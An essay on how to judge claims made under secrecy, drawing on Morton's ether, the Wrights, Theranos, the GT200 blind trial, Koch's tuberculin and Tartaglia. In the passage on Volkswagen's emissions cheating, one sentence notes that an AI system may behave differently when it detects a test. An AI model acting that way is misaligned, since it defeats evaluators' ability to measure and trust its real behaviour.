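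After another operation the next day, the surgeons refused to keep using a secret preparation. In early November Morton told them what it was, and they used it for a leg amputation on 7 November. He received his patent five days later, but it earned him almost nothing because anyone could buy ether and doctors largely ignored the patent. The episode is a clear example of Arrow's point.

The surgeons had watched the substance stop pain in their own patients, so they could believe that it worked without knowing its name. But they needed the name to judge its safety and dose, and medical ethics at the time also opposed secret remedies. Morton's secrecy was therefore weak evidence against his main claim, but it left the question of safety almost completely open. His reason for secrecy was also temporary, so his silence would have looked much worse if he had still been hiding the ingredient a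 year after getting the patent.

### The Wright brothers and payment on results

Orville and Wilbur Wright had a harder version of Arrow's problem, because showing that their aeroplane worked could reveal how it worked. They controlled it partly by twisting the wings, and they feared that a rival who got a good look at the machine could copy this. On 5 October 1905 they flew about 24 miles near Dayton, Ohio. They stopped flying later that month and didn't resume until May 1908. In the meantime they refused to show the aeroplane to buyers who hadn't signed a contract.

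Many people thought the Wright brothers were making up their flights. In January 1906 *Scientific American* published an article about their airplane's "fabled performances", arguing that American reporters could hardly have missed something so sensational. The next month the Paris edition of the *New York Herald* wrote that the brothers were either "fliers or liars".

The Wrights had left a fair amount of public evidence. The beekeeper Amos Root saw one of their flights in 1904 and described it in his magazine, *Gleanings in Bee Culture*, in January 1905. *Scientific American* changed its position in April 1906, after its editors wrote to witnesses the Wrights had named and received replies confirming the flights.

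The brothers also proposed contracts that paid them only if the machine flew. In October 1905 they offered the US War Department an aeroplane that it would have to accept only after successful trial flights. The department's Board of Ordnance and Fortification replied that it would do nothing until someone showed it a machine that could fly level and carry an operator. The board had reason to be wary, since it had put $50,000 into Samuel Langley's aeroplane, which fell into the Potomac River twice in 1903. But unlike Langley, the Wrights were not asking for public money in advance.

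An offer like the Wrights' is evidence because an honest inventor can expect to profit from making it, while a fraud can expect to lose money. Suppose that preparing for a trial costs $5,000 (an invented figure) and that success earns $25,000, the price the US Army eventually agreed with the Wrights. An inventor with a 90% chance of passing expects to gain $17,500. Someone with a 1% chance expects to lose $4,750 and would do better not to make the offer.

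This reasoning fails in two cases. A fraud who never expects the buyer to accept risks nothing by making the offer, and can use it to impress investors. An inventor who is honestly mistaken about his machine will also make the offer, because he believes he has the 90% chance, so payment on results is better at exposing dishonesty than error.

The Army's own experience suggests how much to discount such offers. In December 1907 it invited bids for an aeroplane, required a deposit of 10% of the price, and promised to pay only after the machine passed its trials. It received 41 bids, but only three met its terms. One of those three bidders soon withdrew. Another, Augustus Herring, underbid the Wrights by $5,000 but never delivered a working aeroplane. So even among bidders willing to put down money, only one in three had a machine that could do the job.

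Wilbur Wright convinced most Europeans that the brothers' claims were true by flying in front of a crowd near Le Mans in August 1908. The brothers arguably waited too long, since their US patent had already published their method of control in May 1906. They didn't trust the patent to protect them while they had no buyer, which was probably reasonable, but they had less reason to hide the machine after 1906.

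### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos in 2003 and claimed it could run the full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. By 2015 investors valued it at $9 billion. Theranos gave much the same reason for its secrecy as the Wrights had, but it also gave that reason for withholding information that would have done little to help a competitor.

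*Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* (Carreyrou, 2015, *The Wall Street Journal*) reported that Theranos's own device, the Edison, was handling only 15 kinds of test in December 2014, according to a former senior employee. Theranos ran about 60 more on other companies' machines after diluting the small samples, and about 130 on ordinary machines with blood drawn from the arm by needle. The company disputed the figure of 15 but would not give another, citing "trade secrets". It gave the same reason for refusing to say whether it diluted samples.

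The design of the Edison was an ordinary trade secret. The number of tests it could run was barely a trade secret, if at all, because knowing it would not help a competitor build the device. Dilution is less clear, since a way of preparing samples can be valuable. But laboratory experts told Carreyrou that frequent dilution was poor practice, so Theranos had a reason other than competition to keep it secret.

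Theranos could have offered a good test without revealing how its machine worked. Someone could have drawn two blood samples from each of several volunteers, sent one to Theranos and the other to a hospital, and compared the results.

Kevin Hunter, a laboratory consultant for the pharmacy chain Walgreens, asked for a small version of this test in August 2010. An excerpt from Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood*, published online by Knopf Doubleday, describes Hunter's plan. Theranos would measure vitamin D in his blood and a colleague's, and both men would have the same test that evening at Stanford Hospital, where he had a pathologist standing by. Holmes refused, saying he had given too little notice, though he had asked two weeks earlier. She also refused his request to see the laboratory.

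Short notice doesn't explain why a company that was negotiating with a national pharmacy chain never arranged the test for another day. KFF Health News' *Beginning Days Of Walgreens-Theranos Partnership In The Spotlight* (2016) reports that in spring 2011 a scientist at Johns Hopkins University told Holmes his researchers needed to check the device in their own laboratory, and she agreed to provide one. Walgreens still entered the partnership without fully validating the technology.

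Hunter had chosen his test well. In early 2014 Theranos employees split some proficiency-testing samples, which outside organisations use to check laboratories' accuracy, and ran them on both the Edison and other companies' machines. The results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and prostate cancer. Former employees told Carreyrou that the company's president, Sunny Balwani, then ordered them to stop using the Edison on such samples and to report only the other machines' results. Theranos replied that preservatives in the samples could interfere with its technology and that there was no comparable group of laboratories to judge it against.

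Erika Cheung, a laboratory associate, later testified about another vitamin D test. *Startup Ethics* recounts that the Edison failed its quality check twice, and that a colleague then deleted two data points, tested the patient's sample and sent out a result.

Theranos submitted to some outside scrutiny. It sought clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for more than 120 tests, and in July 2015 it announced the first clearance, for a herpes test. That was real evidence about the herpes test, but the company was selling more than 200 others. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later alleged that Theranos's analyser could perform only about 12 of the company's tests. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), the SEC also alleged that the company often used other manufacturers' machines to test blood that potential investors gave at demonstrations. The SEC (2018)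 said that Theranos and Holmes settled without admitting or denying the allegations, but in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

People inside the company did most of the exposing. One employee complained to New York State's public-health laboratory under a false name in March 2014, and several others talked to Carreyrou or gave him emails. But outsiders could also run something close to Hunter's comparison without asking permission, because Theranos was by then selling tests to the public. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York, who had hoped to use the technology themselves, had 60 people take 22 laboratory tests each, comparing Theranos's finger-prick results with ordinary blood draws. BioPharma Dive reports that they began four months before Carreyrou's article and found significant variability between the laboratories. Theranos disputed the study, but in 2016 it invalidated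 two years of its own test results, according to BioSpace's *Walgreens’ Execs Ignored Doubts in Theranos’ Technology in Fear of Deal Crumbling*.

### Stealth research

Months before the exposé, John Ioannidis, an outsider who studies research methods at Stanford University, publicly questioned Theranos based only on its silence. In *Stealth research* (Ioannidis, 2015), he noted that business newspapers and magazines had covered the company widely but that it was missing from the peer-reviewed medical literature. His search of PubMed on 5 January 2015 found two articles with Theranos employees among the authors, both on unrelated subjects. He called working without peer-reviewed publication "stealth research".

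He complained that stealth research left everyone unable to tell "possibly brilliant ideas" from aggressive announcements, but he didn't accuse Theranos of fraud. The Stanford Daily reports that the company's lawyers cited the FDA approval it had obtained and tried to get him to recant or soften the criticism, but he refused. The biochemist Eleftherios Diamandis raised similar doubts later in 2015. Dark Daily (2015) quotes an editorial that summarised his concern as a lack of independent evaluation.

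Ioannidis turned out to be right to worry, but one correct suspicion doesn't show how strong silence is as evidence. That also depends on how often honest companies are silent. Ioannidis, Ioana Cristea and Eli Cahan collected relevant figures for a second paper with the same main title, *Stealth research* (2019). They counted the peer-reviewed papers that each of 47 health companies had helped to write. All 47 had reached valuations of at least $1 billion; 18 were still private start-ups, and 29 had "exited", usually through a sale or a stock-market listing.

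Muoio reports in *Most digital health unicorns lack peer-reviewed research data* that the start-ups had 425 papers and the exited companies 413. The genetic-testing firm 23andMe accounted for 107 of the start-ups' papers. Only 8% of the start-ups' papers and 11% of the exited companies' were highly cited, meaning they had at least 50 citations. Ioannidis told MedCity News (2019) that this threshold was arbitrary. Twenty-two of the 47 companies had no highly cited paper, and MedTech Dive reports that eight had no papers at all.

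Nobody has accused most of these companies of fraud, so the figures give a rough idea of how common silence is among honest ones. If 22 in 47 honest companies lack a highly cited paper, and every fraudulent company lacks one, this kind of silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.47 and would lower a claim's probability from 50% to 32%. If silence instead means having no papers at all, and every fraudulent company has none, the ratio is 0.17 and the probability would fall from 50% to 15%.

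Both calculations make silence look like stronger evidence than it is, because some fraudulent companies do publish. Theranos had its two unrelated articles, so the stricter measure would have missed the company that prompted the research. Acerta Pharma, one of the 47, had a highly cited paper but was found to have fabricated preclinical data for its main leukaemia drug, according to The Stanford Daily. Outcome Health had no papers, and a jury convicted its founders of fraud in 2023, but they had cheated advertisers and investors over advertising, which a medical journal would not have examined.

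Investors also objected to using papers as the measure. Racquel Bracken of the investment firm Venrock argued that the sample leaned towards technology companies, which have less reason to publish biology. Cahan answered that fewer than a third were digital health companies. Nina Kjellson of Canaan Partners said papers are only a small part of the checking that start-ups go through, and that demanding them would burden young companies. Ioannidis accepted that publishing can't be a start-up's priority and asked for perhaps "just a single paper" that documents the central claim well.

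His request is sensible because one good paper costs little compared with what these companies are worth. But the companies have little financial reason to write it. The 2019 study found no significant correlation between a company's valuation and its publications. A later review, *Top-funded digital health companies offering lifestyle interventions for dementia prevention*, found no qualifying evidence for 7 of 10 companies and no direct link between funding and relevant publications. One company with €0.1 million in funding had as many such publications as another with €29.3 million. Investors may be relying on data they see in private, or they may be behaving like the receivers in the laboratory game. Either way, if investors don't penalize silence, market pressure won't force companies to disclose their evidence.

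Ioannidis later said in his *2024 Association of American Physicians Presidential Address* that stealth was becoming particularly common in fields like AI, where companies have far more data and computing power than universities. He warned that publicly funded research may become obsolete if these companies decline to share.

### How to judge a reason for secrecy

A claimant who gives a reason for secrecy is in effect claiming that disclosure would do some harm. An outsider can check first whether that reason applies to everything withheld, and then whether an honest claimant with the same reason would still offer some test.

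| What was withheld | Reason | Would disclosure reveal the secret? | Test offered instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of Morton's preparation | Patent not yet granted | Yes | Operations at a hospital |
| Close view of the Wrights' aeroplane | Fear of copying before a sale | Yes | Trial flights before payment |
| Number of tests the Edison ran | Trade secret | No | None |
| Comparison of Theranos's results with a hospital's | Too little notice | No | None |

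The earlier table of twenty claims gives only a rough idea of how much a missing test should count against a claim. Four of the nine false claims had passed no outside test (Redheffer's machine, Keely's motor, the ADE 651 bomb detector and the Huemul fusion project). All nine genuine claims had passed at least one. Laplace's rule turns those counts into 5 in 11 and 1 in 11, which makes a likelihood ratio of 0.2 and would lower a claim's probability from 50% to 17%. The counts are very small, and the table records tests passed, while the question here is about tests offered. GCHQ is in the table only because outsiders rediscovered its method. Still, a ratio of about 0.2 seems more realistic for refusing a harmless test than the 0.90 that the worked example gave to secrecy about a mechanism.

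Related refusals to disclose, like repeated demonstrations, shouldn't be counted as separate evidence. If an organisation has a rule of disclosing nothing, as GCHQ did for decades, its silence about its design, data and test results reflects that one rule, which honest and dishonest claimants might both adopt. Theranos, by contrast, constantly gave interviews and advertised its tests, and cited trade secrets only when the questions became awkward. Silence only on the points where bad news would appear counts much more against a claim than silence about everything.

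A claimant who says the information is dangerous, rather than commercially valuable, may have grounds for withholding the output and the test details as well as the mechanism. That leaves fewer harmless tests to request, so a refusal is weaker evidence against the claim.

Finally, an offer of a test only helps if the test could go badly for the claimant. Theranos was willing to prick investors' fingers and send the blood away for analysis, but it wouldn't let Hunter take the same test at Stanford Hospital on the same day.

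## Demonstrations run by the claimant and tests run by outsiders

Theranos could risk pricking investors' fingers because it chose which machine tested the blood. Most controlled demonstrations leave the claimant some choice like this. Even an audience that watches closely may learn very little, because any trickery happens in the part that only the claimant controls.

### What the claimant chooses

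Someone has to choose a demonstration's venue, inputs, measuring instruments, start time and judge, and each choice gives a dishonest claimant a different way to cheat.

| Choice | What a cheat can do with it | What an outsider can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | Hide a power source in the walls or floor | Move the device to another building |
| Inputs | Use cases whose answers the operator knows | Choose cases at random and hide the answers |
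| Instruments | Rig a gauge, or pass off a tube as a wire | Bring other instruments |
| Moment | Wait until the trick is ready, and cancel if it isn't | Fix the date and count every attempt |
| Judge | Define success to fit the result | Write down the pass mark beforehand |

Honest claimants can go wrong here too, because easy inputs and a generous definition of success will fool the person who chose them.

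Charles Redheffer relied on controlling the venue. In 1812 he exhibited a machine in Philadelphia that supposedly ran forever without fuel, and he asked for public money to build a larger one. When inspectors came in January 1813, he kept them behind a barred window, saying they might damage the machine. Redheffer said the machine was driving a second device through a set of gears. But Coleman Sellers, who had come with his father Nathan, one of the inspectors, noticed that some of the gear teeth were worn on the wrong side, which meant that the second device was driving the machine. Nathan Sellers then had an engineer, Isaiah Lukens, build a similar machine with clockwork hidden inside it.

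Redheffer moved to New York, where the steamboat engineer Robert Fulton went to see the machine later that year. Fulton heard it speed up and slow down within each turn, as a hand-cranked machine does. He offered to pay for any damage and pulled away thin strips of wood between the machine and the wall. The strips hid a catgut belt that led to an upper room, where an old man was turning a crank.

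Fulton and Coleman Sellers both got their evidence from details that Redheffer hadn't thought to control, but an audience can't count on such oversights. John Keely, also of Philadelphia, announced in 1872 that he had found a new force, and investors funded his work on a motor until he died in 1898. In demonstrations at his own workshop, he tore ropes apart and bent iron bars using what he said was energy released from water. After his death, the son of one of his main backers searched the building with engineers and scientists. They found a three-ton steel sphere under the floor, apparently a tank for compressed air, and tubes hidden in the structure of the house.

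Keely's demonstrations succeeded for 26 years, but all of them could have depended on the same tank. His investors would have learned more by testing the motor in another building for an afternoon.

### A blind trial of the GT200

In a black-box test, outsiders rather than the claimant choose the inputs and score the outputs, and they don't need to see inside the system. The fake bomb detectors of the 2000s suited this kind of test well because anyone could carry one into another building.

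Two British companies sold the ADE 651 and the GT200, each a plastic handgrip with a swivelling antenna. The user inserted a card for the target substance, walked about, and waited for the antenna to point. Iraq reportedly spent £52 million on the ADE 651. *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector* (Mochán and Ramírez-Solís, 2013) reports that Mexico bought more than 940 GT200s for roughly $22,000 to $45,000 each, and that the manufacturer claimed the device could detect trillionths of a gram from 5 kilometres away.

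In an article published by the Thai human rights group CrCF (2010), a measurement scientist recalls a man asking him about a mysterious detector that was leading to many arrests. The man couldn't tell him how it worked, so the scientist understandably felt unable to form an opinion. But he could have suggested hiding something and seeing whether the detector found it.

Mochán and Ramírez-Solís, two Mexican physicists, tested the GT200 detector in October 2011. They ran the test in an abandoned ballroom, 90 metres by 20, with eight identical cardboard boxes. The Mexican Army had refused an earlier offer of a scientific test, citing its purchase contract, but a judge in a criminal trial ordered it to take part in this one. The soldiers had to find 1,663 capsules of a stimulant and four bullets, which the GT200 had supposedly already detected in the defendant's house.

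They formed a hiding team and a searching team, each with one soldier and one physicist. Every search then went as follows:

1. While the searchers waited in an annexe, the hiding team tossed a coin three times to choose a box, and the soldier put the sample inside it.
2. The hiders left by one door and the searchers came in by another, so that they never met.
3. The searching soldier chose a box with the GT200 and marked its lid without opening it.
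4. The searchers left, and the hiders came back to record which box he had marked.

The separate doors were important because three yes-or-no signals are enough to identify one box in eight, so a few coughs could have ruined the experiment.

The physicists also tried to prevent later excuses. One soldier worried that sick neighbours might have medicine at home that could attract the detector. He had a table of coffee and soft drinks removed and complained that an envelope smelled of marijuana. The physicists addressed each objection, let him place the boxes wherever he liked, and had both soldiers sign a statement that the conditions were suitable.

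Before the blind searches, the soldiers did four in which everyone watched where the sample was placed, and the GT200 found it every time. They took a break after the third because the operator said he was tired and that the device stops working when its operator is fatigued. In the 20 blind searches, the GT200 found the sample three times.

The score only means something next to the score that guessing would produce. If each guess has probability p of being right, the probability of exactly k correct guesses in n searches is:

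P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With eight boxes, each guess has a 1/8 chance of being right, so someone guessing would expect 2.5 hits in 20 searches. The table also includes a four-box test by the Thai government in February 2010, in which the GT200 was right 4 times out of 20, according to Reuters' *THAILAND* (2010).

| Test | Boxes | Searches | Hits expected from guessing | Actual hits | Chance of guessing at least as well |
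|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, sample hidden in view | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.02% |
| Mexico, blind | 8 | 20 | 2.5 | 3 | 46% |
| Thailand, blind | 4 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 77% |

In the first row's test, the GT200's operator had watched his colleague hide the sample. A useless detector would do as well as a perfect one in those conditions, so the likelihood ratio is about 1, even though the GT200 would look remarkable to someone who saw only that row.

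The blind result, by contrast, is strong evidence against the detector. A detector that worked 80% of the time would get exactly three hits about once in 1.3 billion such trials, while guessing would produce that score 23% of the time. Even a detector that worked half the time would be about 200 times less likely than guessing to produce it.

Human Rights Watch's *Thailand* (2010) quotes its Asia director, Brad Adams, as saying that the GT200 "performs worse than a roll of the dice". This slightly overstates the Thai result. The device scored four hits, one fewer than guessing would average, and somebody guessing among four boxes would score four or fewer 41% of the time. The test shows only that the GT200 did no better than chance, which is still a failing result for a bomb detector.

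The Mexican test could also have produced strong evidence in favour of the device. The physicists chose 20 searches so that getting more than half right would count as a clear success. A guesser would get 11 or more right about 7 times in a million, while a detector with an 85% success rate almost always would. If a useless detector could pass only by guessing, a pass would have had a likelihood ratio of about 150,000. But if there was a 1% chance that the soldiers had found a way to signal to each other, a useless detector would have had at least a 1% chance of passing, and the ratio could not have been higher than 100. With guessing already so unlikely to produce a pass, preventing signalling would have strengthened the test more than adding searches.

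### Why users stayed convinced

Mochán and Ramírez-Solís judged that the soldiers were fully confident in the device and did not know it was a fraud. The soldiers were so obviously sincere that the physicists didn't scan them for hidden transmitters.

A freely swinging antenna responds to tiny hand movements, which people make without noticing when they expect a particular result. The Thai news site Prachatai English compares believers in the GT200 to Wilhelm von Osten, the owner of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in Berlin in the early 1900s. Von Osten never charged for the show and was apparently as surprised as anyone by what the horse could do. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to unconscious movements by people who knew the answer, but von Osten rejected the finding and continued to exhibit the horse.

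Ordinary use also produces many apparent successes, partly because soldiers tend to search places they already suspect. If half the houses on a street contained something illegal, an antenna that pointed at random would seem to be right half the time. Checkpoints are even more misleading, because if one car in 10,000 carried a bomb, a detector that never reacted would be right about the other 9,999. Mexican press releases credited the GT200 with hundreds of successful searches, but a count of successes means little without the number of attempts.

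The GT200's misses should have corrected this, but users could explain them away. Thai PBS World's *GT200* describes one such miss from late 2009, when a bomb in a car went off, killing one person and wounding dozens. In one incident, according to Isranews' *Is GT200 a bogus bomb detector like ADE-651?*, the security forces insisted that the bombers had taken their rigged motorcycle away and brought it back after the search. Porntip Rojanasunan, the director of the Justice Ministry's forensic institute, defended the GT200 as "better than nothing".

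The GT200 was probably worse than having no detector. Bangkok Post's *Government bombs out* reports that troops feared for their safety because of the reliance on its readings, and that security officials kept deploying it after it failed the test. Lawyers told Human Rights Watch that about 10% of suspected insurgents arrested since 2007 had been arrested because of a GT200 reading. British courts convicted the sellers of both devices of fraud in 2013.

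### Koch's secret remedy

Robert Koch's claimed cure for tuberculosis is a harder case, because he was sincere and one of the world's best scientists. In 1882 he had discovered the bacterium that causes the disease. In August 1890, at a medical congress in Berlin, he said he had found substances that stopped tuberculosis in guinea pigs. Burke, in *Of postulates and peccadilloes* (1993), points out that Koch gave no data and did not name the substances.

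Koch published his results in human patients that November. *Dr. Koch on Tuberculosis* describes the remedy as a brownish, transparent liquid and says he can't yet reveal its origin or preparation because the research is unfinished. He had injected himself with a quarter of a cubic centimetre, which caused fever and vomiting. A much smaller dose had little effect on healthy people but caused a strong fever in people with tuberculosis. In lupus, a tuberculosis of the skin, the diseased spots swelled, died and fell off.

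He then made the much larger claim that within four to six weeks, patients in the first stage of lung tuberculosis were all "free from every symptom of disease". He left out the statistics and individual cases, saying that the doctors who had supplied the patients would publish them.

*Koch's Treatment—and Other Treatments*, a retrospective from July 1891, reports that 2,000 doctors and probably as many patients went to Berlin. Burke quotes *The Lancet* as explaining that people would have disbelieved the announcement from almost anyone else, but that Koch "seldom made a statement which he could not justify". The surgeon Joseph Lister thought that only people who didn't know Koch's "beautiful character" could complain about a secret remedy.

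A Texas journal argued more practically in *Koch's "Cure"* (December 1890) that Koch had no reason to keep the remedy secret for money, since Germany would make him rich anyway if it worked. But Gradmann (2001), in *Robert Koch and the Pressures of Scientific Research*, found that Koch expected it to earn several million marks a year. The journal also reasoned that the liquid couldn't be a culture of the tuberculosis bacterium and must contain some kind of germ-killer. This was wrong too, since the remedy came from the bacterium and didn't kill it.

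Other journals were more cautious. *Koch's Discovery*, published in Buffalo, New York, in December 1890, warned that Koch's reputation had led many people to treat an experiment as proven, and advised doctors not to use the remedy until they knew what it was. The best assessment was probably *Koch's Cure*, which the British weekly *The Hospital* published on 22 November, about a week after Koch's paper. Its writer had no access to the remedy or the patients, but made two good points using only what Koch had published.

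The journal doubted Koch's cure partly because of the base rate. Drugs that act on one particular disease were extremely rare, and no single man's authority had ever established one. Koch had also described patients who were "almost cured" and patients who could be cured in the early stages of the disease, but he hadn't identified anyone who was definitely and permanently cured. The journal would remain "anxious to believe but hard to be convinced" until competent doctors in several countries reported such patients.

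### The clinics test an unknown liquid

Unlike Keely, Koch let other people take his product away. He sent samples to doctors in Germany and abroad, and some reached people he hadn't chosen. Russell's *Our New York Letter* (January 1891) describes a doctor in New Haven who got his supply through a Yale professor's friend in Heidelberg. Doctors were injecting the remedy even though, according to *Koch’s Treatment of Tuberculosis*, a University of Pennsylvania commission reported in December that "absolutely nothing" was known about its nature.

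*A Sober Critic of Koch*, in *The Hospital* of 27 December, reports that the British lung specialist Theodore Williams examined about 100 patients with lung tuberculosis in Berlin and could say with certainty that eight had improved. He thought similar patients would have done as well in an ordinary London chest hospital. He found that Koch's colleagues called a patient cured when injections stopped producing a reaction, even though some of these patients still had bacteria in their sputum. These colleagues therefore still defined success, although Koch had given up control of the product. Most of Williams's patients had been in treatment for only two to four weeks, so his figures were better evidence against a rapid cure than against a slow one.

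On 7 January 1891 the pathologist Rudolf Virchow reported on autopsies of 21 patients who had died after treatment with Koch's remedy. Koch had said that it destroyed diseased tissue, and Virchow could check this by examining the tissue, although patients who have died are a poor sample for estimating how often a remedy works. *Virchow and Koch* (January 1891) quotes him on a case in which the membranes of the brain were badly inflamed while the tubercles, the small lumps that the disease produces, showed no sign of shrinking. Elsewhere the remedy did destroy tissue, and Virchow feared that this could release living bacteria and start new infections (Kestler and Tyler, 2022, *Latent tuberculosis testing through the ages*).

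Koch revealed the composition eight days later. *The Koch Secret Announced* (February 1891) quotes him describing it as a glycerine extract from pure cultures of tuberculosis bacteria. Gradmann writes that he revealed it only under pressure, and that two other scientists had already worked out where the liquid came from. When people began to doubt the remedy, Koch couldn't produce the guinea pigs he had supposedly cured. The table of twenty claims lists his own animal trials as the best test that tuberculin passed, which now seems to give those trials too much credit.

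The Prussian government then published results from its hospitals. Burke counts 55 clinical studies with 2,172 patients and over 17,500 injections between September 1890 and January 1891. The *Official Report of the Results of Koch’s Treatment* (May 1891) summarises outcomes for 1,769 of the patients.

| Outcome | Internal tuberculosis, mostly lungs | External tuberculosis, such as skin and joints |
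|---|---|---|
| Cured | 13 (1.2%) | 15 (2.1%) |
| Substantially improved | 171 (16%) | 148 (21%) |
| Improved | 194 (18%) | 237 (33%) |
| Unimproved | 586 (55%) | 298 (42%) |
| Died | 46 (4%) | 9 (1%) |
| No outcome listed | 51 (5%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Total | 1,061 | 708 |

Koch claimed a reliable cure only for early cases, and these figures combine all stages. But if even a tenth of the patients with internal disease were early cases, his claim implied more than 100 cures, and the hospitals found 13.

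Whether the remedy helped a little is much harder to answer, because nobody had a comparison group. Kaufmann (2021), in *Vaccine Development Against Tuberculosis Over the Last 140 Years*, notes that doctors would have expected the reported improvements with ordinary care. *Koch's Treatment—and Other Treatments* compared the cure rate with older records, in which a sixth of one doctor's patients and about 7% of another's had recovered. The comparison is unfair because those doctors had collected their cases over 10 and 34 years, while the Prussian hospitals had only a few months.

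By May *The Hospital* had declared the cure a failure in *A Funeral Oration*. Koch never agreed and brought out an improved version in 1897. Gradmann concludes that Koch had deceived himself. Koch saw tissue dying around the bacteria and took this for healing because it fitted a theory of the disease he had formed years before.

The liquid, which Koch later called tuberculin, turned out to be valuable for diagnosis instead. The Viennese doctor Clemens von Pirquet introduced a skin test based on it in 1907, and Charles Mantoux improved the method the next year. Doctors still use a purified form to find people who carry the infection, including those who aren't ill. Koch had predicted that his remedy would be useful in diagnosis, although he meant it for detecting active disease. The sceptics were right that the liquid was not a cure, but *Virchow and Koch* went too far in suggesting that it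 might be as useless for diagnosis as for treatment.

### What Koch's reputation was worth

People who trusted Koch's name were right that he wasn't a swindler, that the liquid had a powerful and unusual effect, and that he would reveal its composition, which he did about two months after publishing his results. Their only mistake was to believe that it cured people, and a cure was what the patients in Berlin wanted.

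A claimant's reputation is mainly evidence against fraud, so it supports a claim less than it seems to when honest error is common. In an invented example, 10 of 100 secret remedies are genuine, 45 are frauds and 45 are honest mistakes. If a claimant's reputation rules out fraud completely, the chance that the remedy is genuine rises only from 10% to 18%. A good reputation should also make honest error less likely, but how much less depends on whether the new claim resembles the ones that earned the reputation.

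Koch's tuberculosis claim didn't closely resemble his earlier ones. He had become famous for identifying bacteria, using methods that he described and other scientists could repeat. In August 1890 he told the congress that he was departing from his custom by reporting unfinished work. The base rate for his published and repeatable discoveries was excellent, but this was an unpublished cure for a disease that nobody had ever cured. He was also under unusual pressure. Burke cites a colleague who said that government officials had badgered Koch to announce the discovery, and Gradmann describes his rivalry with Louis Pasteur, whose vaccines had brought him money and a research institute.

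Reputations also misled people who were choosing between experts. In January 1891, *Koch and the Consumption Cure*, in *The Hospital*, complained that "names have been weighed instead of facts". That September, months after the Prussian figures came out, a writer in the Buffalo journal still expected success, "judging the man by his past efforts". *Koch vs. Virchow* reminded readers that Virchow had wrongly opposed Koch over the bacterium in 1882. That was a fair comparison of their records on tuberculosis, but it favoured the man who was wrong this time, and by then anyone could have looked at the patients' results instead.

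### Judging a product without its recipe

*Virchow and Koch* advised doctors to experiment with the liquid as if it had "absolutely unknown properties" and to ignore Koch's conclusions. This was sound advice, because testing whether a remedy cures people requires a supply of it, patients, and some idea of what would have happened without it. Koch knew the recipe and was still mistaken about the effect. Williams and Virchow had both reached their findings before Koch revealed the composition, and the revelation gave nobody a reason to revise them.

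The Buffalo journal had a good reason for objecting to unknown remedies, though. Doctors were testing this one on sick people, and some of the patients died. If the doctors had known that the liquid was an extract of tuberculosis bacteria, they might have been more careful with the dose or tried it on more animals first. Secrecy didn't prevent a verdict on tuberculin, but it probably meant that more patients were harmed before there was one. Secrecy matters little when a bomb detector is tested in a ballroom, because nobody is harmed if it fails.

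### Where black-box tests break

The most common weakness is too few trials. If the GT200 had found the right box in a single blind search, the result would have favoured a detector that is right 80% of the time over guessing by only 6.4 to 1. Even a perfect score can mislead, because a detector that misses one bomb in eight still has a 7% chance of getting through 20 searches without a miss. Tests of this size are much better at exposing worthless products than at showing that a product is reliable.

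The inputs may also differ from the ones that matter. Koch urged doctors to begin with lupus because its response was easy to see and, he thought, convincing. He was right. Williams admired the results in lupus, and Burke reports that 83 of 188 lupus patients in the Prussian figures were cured or substantially improved. But most people who came to Berlin had diseased lungs. Easy inputs can still be useful, because failing an easy test is very informative. The Mexican soldiers were looking for over 1,600 capsules with a device that supposedly needed only trillionths of a gram, so their failure was more damning than a failure to find one capsule would have been. Success would have been little evidence about smaller amounts.

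Finally, the product in the test may differ from the one that people buy. A company can send its best unit to the testers, or change the design after passing. Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would not have exposed this, because the software would have detected the repeats too. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. An AI system may similarly behave differently when it picks up signs of a test, even if nobody designed it to cheat.

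## Results that can be checked while the method stays hidden

Volkswagen could use software to cheat on the official test because the test covered only a small part of how the cars would behave. Outsiders can check every output of some products directly, which gives the makers much less opportunity to cheat. The Italian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia relied on such checks in 1535, when he won a contest using a method he refused to reveal.

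### Tartaglia's thirty equations

The method solved certain cubic equations, which contain the cube of the unknown number. Scipione dal Ferro, a lecturer at Bologna, had solved some types by about 1515 but published nothing. MacTutor's *Niccoló Tartaglia and how to solve Cubic Equations* explains that such secrets were valuable because a university teacher's salary and reappointment depended on public contests, in which two scholars set each other problems. Dal Ferro's pupil Antonio Maria Fior, who knew the rule for one type, challenged Tartaglia to such a contest.

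Each man left 30 sealed problems with a Venetian notary, and they allowed 40 or 50 days for the answers. According to History News Network, the loser had to pay for a lavish dinner for each unsolved problem. All of Fior's problems reduced to the equation x³ + px = q, where p and q are known positive numbers. In one, a man sells a sapphire for 500 ducats and makes a profit equal to the cube root of what he paid. If the profit is x, he paid x³, so x³ + x = 500.

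It's hard to solve x³ + x = 500 without a rule, but anyone can check a proposed answer in a minute. The cube of 7.895 is about 492.1, and adding 7.895 makes 500.0. The answer is right to three decimal places, and checking it doesn't require knowing who found it or how.

MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan* quotes Tartaglia's own account in translation. He says he solved all 30 problems in two hours, having found the rule only eight days before the notary was due to collect them. Fior solved none of Tartaglia's problems, which were all of different kinds. The mathematician Zuanne da Coi told Tartaglia that he found the two hours hard to believe. Even if Tartaglia took longer, solving 30 problems chosen by an opponent was strong evidence that he had a rule, especially as a standard treatise said that no general rule could exist.

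The rule itself is short. Find two numbers u and v such that u − v = q and u × v = (p/3)³. Then:

x = ∛u − ∛v

For x³ + 6x = 20, u is √108 + 10 and v is √108 − 10. The difference between their cube roots is 2, which solves the equation because 2³ + 6 × 2 = 20.

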